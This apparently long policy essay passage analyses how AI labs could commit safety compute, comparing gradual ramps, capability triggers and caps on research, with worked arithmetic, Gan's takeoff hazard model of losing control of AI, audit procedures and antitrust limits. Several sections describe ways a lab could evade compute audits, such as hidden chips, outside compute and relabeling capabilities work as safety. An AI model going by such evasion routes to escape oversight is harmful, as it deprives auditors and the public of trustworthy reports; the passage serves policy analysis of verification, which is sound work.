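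Measuring safety compute as a share of the total also has drawbacks. If a lab quadruples its compute and keeps the safety share at 6%, its safety researchers have four times as much compute to use, but the share doesn't change. The amount matters most for whether researchers can run their experiments, while the share shows whether safety is keeping up with capabilities. A lab should therefore say which one it is promising, and preferably publish both.

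The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a much more precise promise. Labs would devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an outside measure of how capable models are, and more as the score rose further.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where plants often spend at least 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. To choose the score, ptd compared the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3–6 billion cost of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The ratio is about 150, or slightly more than seven doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, a disaster of Chernobyl's size would correspond to a score of about 205, 36 points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. ptd called the doubling assumption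 heavily simplified and inaccurate, so 205 is not a real estimate of when such a disaster becomes possible. But outsiders can check whether any released model has reached that score. Checking the 25% is harder, because people first have to agree on what counts as safety work.

### What counts as safety research

Much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, among its current alignment methods. The same method makes chatbots more useful to customers. The Superalignment team's main goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, and such a system could probably do other AI research too.

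Suppose a lab uses 6% of its research compute on projects that only improve safety, 14% on projects that improve both safety and capabilities, and 80% on projects that only improve capabilities. Its safety share is 6% under a strict definition and 20% under a broad one. If the lab has promised to reach 20%, it can keep that promise by switching from the strict definition to the broad one, without reallocating any compute.

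In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Ajeya Cotra about stronger ways to secure a shift toward safety, such as a government requirement that labs spend most of their compute on it, or a contract in which the labs agree to spend 50%. Cotra expected the contract to run into antitrust law. She also doubted that a legal requirement of 50% would work, because enforcing it is "not a box-checking exercise." Auditors would have to question every team leader and judge the answers, and she said we don't really have regulators with the technical knowledge to do that.

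Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, avoid some of this difficulty by defining capabilities work instead. They want a definition under which limiting that work slows AI progress, even if companies rename or adjust their projects to escape the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if those experts disagree about how useful it is.

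A rule that counted everything a lab does as capabilities work would meet all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield still exempt some activities, so that labs can use their remaining compute for safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss useful capabilities work, and they ignore activities that need little compute. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development could be removed.

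That approach suits a cap on capabilities research better than a promise to raise the safety share. Counting a mixed project as capabilities work makes a cap stricter than it should be, but the cap still serves its purpose. If a ramp used the same definition, a lab would get no credit for a project that improved both safety and capabilities, even if it was the most useful safety research the lab could do. A broad definition of safety work would give the lab full credit for work it might have done anyway to improve its products.

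Labs could reduce this problem by reporting the share under both definitions. If the narrow figure in the example rose from 6% to 12% and the broad one from 20% to 26%, the lab would have moved more compute to work that only improves safety. If only the broad figure rose, outsiders could reasonably ask which projects the lab had relabeled. The mixed projects also matter because, in Gan's model, committing compute early has the largest downside when safety research also advances capabilities.

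### How verified disclosures would work

Compute is probably the easiest of a lab's resources to check. A United Nations brief (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon, partly because only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

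Larsen and Dean describe in detail a five-step procedure for a lab to report its compute use. Their cap on capabilities research depends on these reports, but the reports would be just as useful for checking a promise about safety.

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, it also records who owns the job, the code and data involved, and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that came out of it. For customer use, it records whether the conversations will feed into training.
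2. The lab converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, because a newer chip does more work in an hour. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. The lab estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, equipment that is out of service and new racks that have not started running.
4. Every two weeks, the lab publishes how it divided its compute, how it made the estimate, how it converted the hours and how large the errors might be. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. It picks these at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to come up.
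5. An independent auditor checks the report.

In Larsen and Dean's example of a lab with no cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The figures are illustrative, but they show how the choice of total changes the reported share. Other research gets 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, and a lab could truthfully publish either number. The third step matters because the example has more idle compute than other research, and a lab that overstated its idle compute by a few percentage points could hide as much work as its entire safety program.

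The random sample would give outsiders a useful check on the labels. If a fraction f of the compute in the sampled category is really capabilities work, the chance that at least one of 30 projects exposes it is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

With f at 10%, the chance of catching at least one mislabeled project is about 96%. With f at 2%, the chance is 45% for a single report, but it rises to 97% over six reports, or twelve weeks, if the lab draws a new sample each time. This assumes that a reader can recognize a mislabeled project from a short description, which is a smaller version of Cotra's problem, but judging 30 projects is much easier than interviewing every team.

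Larsen and Dean want labs to publish these reports where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. A chief executive and board who could be liable for an error would have a reason to check the figures themselves. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said in the post introducing it that they were not very confident in any particular detail.

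### Hidden chips and mislabeled work

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a binding limit would have a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie about the figures, or employees might conspire without telling them. The two loopholes that worry Larsen and Dean most are using outside compute and mislabeling capabilities work as safety. A manager who has to meet a target may mislabel work without meaning to deceive, by persuading himself that a doubtful project counts as safety. Larsen and Dean therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is using neither loophole.

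Lifland says an auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the lab claims and that the lab has no other chips in use. Finding all the lab's chips isn't enough for the second part, because a lab can also buy the work from someone else. It might have another company's model do AI research and then use the results. It might even disguise its own research as customer use by running it on its publicly available model through an outside account.

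Larsen and Dean estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if the lab was trying hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, the audit would be good enough to check a cap on capabilities research but nearly useless for the early years of a slow ramp in the safety share. An auditor could still easily tell whether capabilities research had fallen from two-thirds of the total to a fifth. But a lab that reported a safety share of 6% might have a true share of zero, and a promised increase of three points a year would not exceed the error in the first two years.

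Physical measurements could make it harder to hide computing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor around a chip's power supply to record the current the chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or answering queries. A statistical model fitted only to the current from permitted work (idling and answering queries) flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, continuous monitoring detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

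This result is promising but has two practical problems. Continuous monitoring raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, auditors would face about 270,000 false alarms a day. The method also has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training, so an auditor would have to supervise the recording closely.

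Even a perfect sensor of this kind could not determine whether a training run counts as safety work, because training a model to resist manipulation and training it to write better code may draw much the same current. Kimpson's method could help establish that a lab has declared all its training runs, which is part of what Lifland asks of an auditor, but someone would still have to read the code and judge the purpose of each run.

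Auditors may not be able to share all the evidence they see. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study, but METR had kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Auditors checking what percentage of its resources a lab devotes to safety would need at least the same rights. Their results should be easier to publish than METR's study, because a percentage reveals less about a lab's methods than evidence about how its research works, though rivals could still learn something about the lab's priorities.

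### What labs publish now

Cotra wanted to see separate figures for the shares of human staff, AI labor and training effort that go to safety, but no frontier lab appears to publish these regularly and have them audited. Anthropic has come closest with the estimate mentioned earlier, that safety used about 6% of its research and development compute, but this covers only one week in July 2026. Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% that week, EconoTimes reported. The two categories may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too.

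Anthropic published these figures voluntarily and explained its methods so that other labs could copy them. In its September post, it said it expected the numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow down. The estimate is therefore a useful starting level for a ramp, but Anthropic has not promised to raise it.

OpenAI has published a figure of about 20% extra compute for monitoring, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 for research into controlling much more capable systems. A company that counted both as safety could report a large increase while its alignment researchers got no more chips than before.

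Monitoring is valuable, and OpenAI had good reason to pay for it after the attack on Hugging Face. Larsen and Dean partly avoid this problem in their figures by listing misuse classifiers separately from research. A lab that promises to raise its safety share should also list monitoring separately from research, or monitoring may take up most of the increase as the lab runs more agents.

Neither company's figures cover staff, although staff numbers should be simple to count. Even the size of the Superalignment team became public mainly because OpenAI was closing it. A lab would have to decide who counts as safety staff, just as it has to decide what counts as safety compute, because many engineers divide their time between security, product work and research. It could start by listing the teams it counts and the number of people in each, which would let outsiders notice when a team disappeared.

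### Falling behind a little at a time

A lab that ignores a capability threshold breaks its commitment at an identifiable moment. Outsiders may disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but they know which model and which decision to ask about. A lab that falls behind on a gradual commitment may never make a decision that looks like a breach. At least three quarterly budget reviews fell between OpenAI's promise and the end of the Superalignment team. Because OpenAI had set no target for any of them, it could have said after each one that the compute would come later.

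Published targets would help, but small shortfalls can be too small to detect. Suppose that a lab promises to raise its safety share by 0.75 points every quarter and raises it by only 0.5. It falls behind by d = 0.25 points each time. If the audit can be wrong by as much as e points, the shortfall is certain to show only after more than

n = e / d

quarters. With an error of one point, that takes a year. With an error of six points, it takes six years, and by then the lab should have raised its share by 18 points but has raised it by 12.

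An auditor can often do better than this by tracking how the reported safety share changes over time. If the method overstates the share by the same amount every quarter, the error cancels out when the auditor compares one report with the next. This works only if the lab classifies its projects consistently. A lab that relabels a few more projects as safety work each quarter can keep the reported share exactly on target, so gradual mislabeling is a more serious threat to a ramp than one large lie at the start.

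A ramp can also carry shortfalls forward. Each quarter, the lab would report the gap between its promised and actual share and add it to a running total, which it would have to make up by exceeding its target later. The lab in the example would be 0.25 points short in the first quarter, 0.5 in the second, 0.75 in the third and 1 in the fourth. These add up to 2.5 points, so it would have to average 0.625 points above its target over the next year. The running total would make the shortfalls hard to overlook, even if none was large enough to look like a scandal.

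The lab could go further and agree not to start another large training run while the total was above a set limit. This would add a trigger to the gradual commitment, but the trigger would depend on the lab's own accounts rather than on a test of what its models can do. Executives who wanted to avoid the trigger would have to lower the target openly. If the target were part of the framework that SB 53 requires, they would also have to publish the change and explain it.

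## How much safety each design buys

A lab can keep its promise fully and still gain little safety if the effort comes too late or is too small. The gain depends mainly on how long a dangerous period lasts and how quickly the lab can move its compute. Nobody has measured either, but simple arithmetic shows how much they matter.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a dangerous period lasts 12 months, from the day a lab's AI could first cause a catastrophe to the day the danger has passed. One month of safety work means spending the lab's full compute on safety for a month, so a lab that spends half its compute on safety for two months also does one month of safety work.

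The trigger lab spends 5% on safety until the dangerous period begins and then has to raise the share to 50%, which takes L months. Its safety work over the year is

0.05L + 0.5(12 − L) = 6 − 0.45L.

The ramp lab's safety spending rises evenly from 30% to 50% over the period, averaging 40%, or 4.8 months of safety work. The trigger lab does more if it can respond in one month (5.55 months of work) and less if it needs six (3.3). The two labs do the same amount when the response time L is about 2.7 months.

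In a dangerous period of D months, the break-even delay is

L = 0.1D / 0.45,

or about 22% of the period. If the danger lasts only six months, the trigger lab has to move its compute within about 1.3 months to match the ramp lab. L counts only the delay that falls inside the dangerous period, so a safety margin of the kind Karnofsky proposed helps. If the trigger takes effect two months before the danger begins, the lab can take 4.7 months to respond and still break even.

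If the ramp lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 30% over the previous year, it diverted 1.5 more months of compute to safety than the trigger lab did. If the danger never comes, that compute is wasted, as are another three months for each further year at 30%. If the danger does come and the trigger lab needs six months to respond, the ramp lab does 1.5 more months of safety work during the dangerous period, the same amount it diverted beforehand. At even odds of danger, the expected gain is 0.75 months, so the ramp is worthwhile only if safety work during the dangerous period is worth at least twice as much as the capabilities research the lab gave up.

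The break-even point moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Break-even delay, 12-month period | Break-even delay, 6-month period |
|---|---|---|
| Every month of compute counts equally | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| The value of a given safety share doubles every six months | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Extra safety compute has diminishing returns | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
| The ramp lab's extra work in the year before also counts, at half value | 1.0 month | None: the ramp lab is always ahead |

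A safety share can gain value because the lab's total compute grows or because its AI workers get better at safety research. Both favor the trigger lab, which does more of its safety work late. Diminishing returns favor the ramp lab, because they make raising the share from 5% to 30% more useful than raising it from 30% to 50%. The row for diminishing returns uses a formula from a more detailed model by the economist Li Gan.

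The example also treats a month of compute as equally useful in both labs. If Gilbert's findings about routines apply, the trigger lab would achieve less in its first months at 50% than a lab with practiced safety teams would in the same months.

### Gan's model of a dangerous period

Gan models takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at everything. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the lab spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

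The hazard at any moment is the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI. It is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, speed is how fast F is rising, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h is the risk of running a model at a given level, which grows with the time spent there. The term k is the risk of each step up, which a lab incurs however slowly it climbs. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. At full speed the hazards add up to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

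Knowledge grows each month in proportion to

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 0.05),

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by studying the models it runs. The other half has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by only half.

A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main version, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. Devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety reaches this limit and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan found reaches the same limit but lowers the risk to 51%. It starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% by the time AI is halfway through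 the capability range.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases the approach removes a little under half of the cumulative hazard.

Early spending does so well partly because most of the danger comes late. Gan puts three-quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range. In the equations, AI research becomes ten times faster by the end, so the lab needs about 15 of the 18 months to cover the first half. Most of the danger therefore falls in the last three months, when nearly everything the lab learned earlier helps protect it.

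All of these schedules begin on the first day of takeoff, so they assume that L is zero. Gan's equations can also be used to estimate what a slow start or a gradual rise would cost:

| Safety share during takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | Scenario input |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | Reported by Gan |
| 5% for three months, then 14.8% | 61% | Calculated from the equations |
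| Rises evenly from 5% to about 25%, averaging 14.8% | 60% | Calculated from the equations |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% | Reported by Gan |
| The same, but starting three months late | 58% | Calculated from the equations |

A delay of three months therefore cancels the advantage of spending early. A ramp that is still near 5% when takeoff begins does slightly worse than a constant share with the same average. It also hurts customers more, because it takes the most compute from them when models are most useful. In this model, the most useful ramp reaches its high level by the time AI automates coding, so the lab avoids an overnight jump from 5% to a quarter or a third of its compute.

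### Who gives up the compute

Most of the paper is about whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves AI progress on schedule, while taking it from research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. On balance, a unit of compute cuts the hazard 25% more when it comes from research than when it comes from customers.

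Taking safety compute from research can still do more harm than taking it from customers. Slower research makes customers wait longer for better models and for any compute they will get when research is finished. If they could then use nearly all of that compute, the delay harms them a lot, and Gan finds it less harmful to take safety compute from them during takeoff. If they could use no more than they already have, some of the safety compute should come from research too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% of compute after takeoff.

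The answer also depends on how a lab divides its compute now. If capabilities research takes more than about 64%, cutting it slightly causes little delay, so it is the better source of compute for safety regardless of what customers can use. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety by slowing capabilities research. He notes, however, that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

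With the small allowance of 11.5%, letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point under the most flexible schedules. Cutting research matters more when society will accept a larger sacrifice. If customers may lose 69% of the service, schedules that leave research alone lower the risk to 30%, while schedules that also cut research lower it to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers could not use the freed compute anyway. A ramp that cuts only customers' service can therefore lower the risk only so far, and a large reduction needs something like a cap on research too.

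### What Gan's numbers depend on

Gan took the main inputs from an example published by the AI Futures Project, which gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In that example, independent risk assessment lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. The result is derived from one group's judgment, so it isn't independent evidence that safety compute works. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), describes its similar inputs as a scenario rather than estimates of catastrophe risk.

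The results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as assumed and the dangers stay the same, the risk at full speed is 93.5%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 88.4%. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the same share lowers the risk from 97.9% to 96.8%, a reduction that hardly justifies it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues at full strength, the 14.5% share leaves the risk above 99%.

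These tests qualify Gan's earlier finding about advance commitments. If the choice is only among constant shares, making it in advance adds little risk unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. This is because customers lose the same amount from a given share however productive the research turns out to be, and the ranking of shares barely changes. But a constant share does 6.7 points worse than the best early-weighted schedule, so a promise to hold the share steady loses far more through its timing than through the regulator not knowing how productive the research will be.

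The exception, safety research that also advances capabilities, may be the normal case. In Gan's three versions with this side effect, compute spent on safety speeds up capabilities a fifth as much as compute spent on capabilities does. The AI Futures Project assumed the same ratio in its modeling, counting 25% of compute on safety as another 5% on capabilities. A regulator would want to check for this side effect before fixing a safety share for years.

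### How much delay a limit buys

Standing limits give a lab more time, which it can waste or use for safety work. Most published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which simulates AI progress with its AI Futures Model.

| Measure | Median delay | Extra safety work at a 5% share | Extra safety work at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | 0.6 months | 6 months |
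| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About two months | 0.1 months | 1 month |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About two weeks | 0.02 months | 0.2 months |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Almost none | 0.04 months |

The last two columns apply the measure from the worked example and show why a limit needs a safety share to go with it. A year's delay at a lab that spends 50% on safety adds more safety work than the difference between the trigger lab and the ramp lab. At a lab that spends 5%, it adds less than three weeks' worth. Larsen and Dean call their estimate for the cap rough. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

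The table gives the cap's delay to what Larsen and Dean call the intelligence explosion, but the waiting periods' delays to the full automation of AI research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60–90 days would delay a later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, by 3.5 to 5 months, and that a wait of 14 days would delay it by about four weeks. The delay grows from roughly the length of the wait at the first milestone to up to twice that length at the second, because each generation of models is developed with less help from the one before.

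Lifland calls the assumptions behind these figures generous, since the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it may achieve less. Delaying pretraining achieves so little because the postponed run can use whatever researchers find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model used for these estimates slightly understates the effect of this delay.

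### How the estimates work

In the AI Futures Model, capability grows with effective training compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. A cut in research compute slows both, because the lab trains on fewer chips and also has fewer chips for the experiments that improve software. A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the model to work out the effect of a tenfold cut. Progress at first falls to a tenth of its former speed. It then partly recovers, since the lab keeps its existing models and goes on improving its software. Over the whole of takeoff, the slowdown factor is

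N = (R × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)),

where R is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If they get much harder, N approaches the full 10. If they don't get harder at all, N equals R. With R = 4 and β = 0.8, for instance, takeoff takes six times as long.

Six is also the post's median estimate, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Another important input, how much software progress depends on compute for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The time gained also scales with the length of takeoff, which is uncertain too. A lab that slows down sixfold gains 15 months if takeoff would have lasted three months, and five years if it would have lasted one year.

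Gan's equations offer a check on the estimate for the cap. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% extends an 18-month takeoff by 4.1 months. Cutting it to 15% would extend takeoff by about 7 months, because Gan assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of its compute. If speed were directly proportional to compute, the extension would be almost 10 months. In the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used, software progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45, so the effect is close to a square root if labor stays the same. But the AIs doing the research also run on the capped chips, so a cap would reduce labor too, and the true response is probably between the square-root and proportional cases.

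Both delays are shorter than a year, mainly because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months, so the slowed lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Without compute growth, Gan's halved research share would cause a delay of 7.5 months instead of 4.1.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. The model excludes by assumption runaway improvement driven by software alone, which is what advocates of caps fear most. It also implies that the form of a cap matters a great deal. A percentage cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so it sets the lab back only once. Westover's cap, fixed at an amount based on spending at the end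 of 2026, would stop research compute from growing.

None of these delay figures accounts for the possibility that the limit fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an international plan to pause software progress while countries build up huge amounts of compute. It warns that if the deal broke down, that compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic cap carries a smaller version of this risk. A lab that went from 15% back to the 64% in Larsen and Dean's illustration would suddenly have more than four times as much compute for capabilities research, so the delay could make the period after the cap more dangerous.

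### Early months or late months

According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable than it is later in takeoff. A waiting period allows faster progress at that stage and slower progress later. It also has a larger effect if takeoff is fast, so someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a waiting period and expect it to have little effect, much as skeptics can accept a trigger.

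Gan's case for early effort does not apply to safety research that gets much more productive as AI improves. Safety's share should grow relative to what customers receive only if that productivity rises more than threefold during takeoff. Gan assumes a tenfold rise for capabilities research, so a rise of more than threefold for safety research is quite possible if AI helps both about equally, though no published measurement establishes whether it would happen.

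### Short and long warnings

The length of the warning matters more than any of these refinements. With an 18-month takeoff, the best customer-funded schedule lowered the risk from 75% at full speed to 51%. When Gan doubled the takeoff to 36 months and kept the full-speed risk at 75%, the best schedule lowered it to 25%. Forecasts of takeoff length vary widely. Gan cites AI Futures Model forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months, in which the slowest tenth of outcomes take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

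Suppose the trigger lab in the worked example needs three months to move its compute. If the danger lasts three months, the trigger lab does 0.15 months of safety work, 88% less than the ramp lab's 1.2. If it lasts 36 months, the ramp lab does 14.4 months of safety work, 14% less than the trigger lab's 16.65. For a lab that expects the danger to come but doesn't know how long it will last, this is a strong argument for having a high safety share in place beforehand. A lab that thinks the danger is unlikely, or is confident it would last for years, has better reason to rely on a trigger and avoid moving compute to safety early.

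The same reasoning applies to limits on research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research compute for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and a progressive tax below the cap for harms that grow more smoothly with capability. Nobody can set up a cap during a three-month emergency, so it has to be in force already.

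A cap in force also lengthens the warning. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the slowdown scales as it does in the LessWrong estimate, takeoff would take about three times as long, and a three-month danger period would last about nine months. The trigger lab would then do 3.15 months of safety work instead of 0.15, and the ramp lab would do 3.6 instead of 1.2.

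## What rivals and the law do to each promise

Competition best explains why Anthropic gave up its pause clause, but it may threaten other kinds of promise just as much. Any lab that slows down gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, even though all would do better by cooperating.

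### One large loss or many small ones

Suppose two labs have the same total compute, and one is three months ahead. If a trigger makes the leader pause for three months while its rival continues, the leader loses its lead.

Now suppose the leader raises its safety share from 5% to 30% over a year and keeps it there. All the extra compute comes from capabilities research, which used everything else. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the leader's speed relative to a rival that stays at 5% is

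v = √((1 − s) / 0.95).

At a share of 30%, v is 0.86, so the leader loses about 1.7 months of its lead each year, plus another 0.8 months during the year of the increase. The lead therefore lasts about 2.3 years, and after that the ramp has set the leader back as much as the pause.

A lab that pauses loses its whole lead at once, while each quarterly increase on the ramp shortens the lead by only about three more days per quarter. Such a small increase is easy to accept, but also easy to skip when a rival is close behind.

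Small steps also let a lab test whether its rivals will follow. It can raise its share, publish the figure and wait, and if they don't follow, it has lost only a few days. A lab that pauses has to stop before it learns whether its rivals will. The test depends on comparable figures from every lab, which don't exist yet. Rivals can also use a published schedule to estimate how much slower the lab will be in two years.

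A standing limit is the hardest of the three promises for a lab to adopt alone. Going from 64% of compute to Larsen and Dean's cap of 15% would cut research speed by about half, and a three-month lead would last less than six months. This is one reason advocates want governments to impose such limits.

Some people think a lab should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Häggström supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness," which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. No frontier lab has accepted an open-ended stop on those terms.

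### When a careless rival lowers the standard

Labs have written their concerns about rivals into their frameworks. Anthropic's appendix on competitors is the most detailed, but OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause with a similar purpose. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk.

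To lower its safeguards under its own rules, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors, but the last one is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. Suppose three labs all have this clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. Each of the three could then lower its safeguards to just above zero. The condition about overall risk would also become easier to meet as the other labs lowered theirs, because each lab's own contribution would look smaller.

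OpenAI applied the 2025 framework to Astra, so the clause still stood in September 2026. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause. But the company was already rewriting the framework, and the new version could drop or loosen the clause.

Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. It wrote in 2025 that its decision to adopt the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. That condition applies to the whole promise and doesn't require proof that a rival has released anything dangerous.

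A ramp could have a competitor clause too. A lab might promise to keep its safety share five points above its rivals' average. If they all cut their shares, it could cut its own.

### What the joint statements of 2026 commit anyone to

People at the leading labs made three public moves toward joint restraint between July and September, none of which included a threshold, a pause or a safety share.

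The Pacing the Frontier letter came first, and more than 1,200 employees had signed it by July 28, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't commit them to anything and can't bind their employers. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said labs had to coordinate to slow down, Axios reported.

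The heads of the labs followed on September 12, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right," Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

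Only Anthropic took on a specific obligation that day. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He left limits on the rate of progress to a later step that would require the whole industry. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that the statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. OpenAI halted training eight days later, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but each acted alone and chose its own terms.

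The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use
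- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These measures could help anyone trying to verify a trigger or a ramp, but a lab could follow all of them and still move as fast as it liked. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start."

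### Why labs can't simply agree on a safety share

An agreement among the labs would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade." As Lawfare explains, courts treat plainly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as a hard case. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the kind of verified joint pause that Anthropic had raised.

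A safety share has the same problem. If four labs agreed to spend 30% of their compute on safety, they would also be agreeing to spend no more than 70% on everything else, including research that improves their products. A court could see that as a limit on output and innovation. The labs might not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because, under the rule of reason, courts consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

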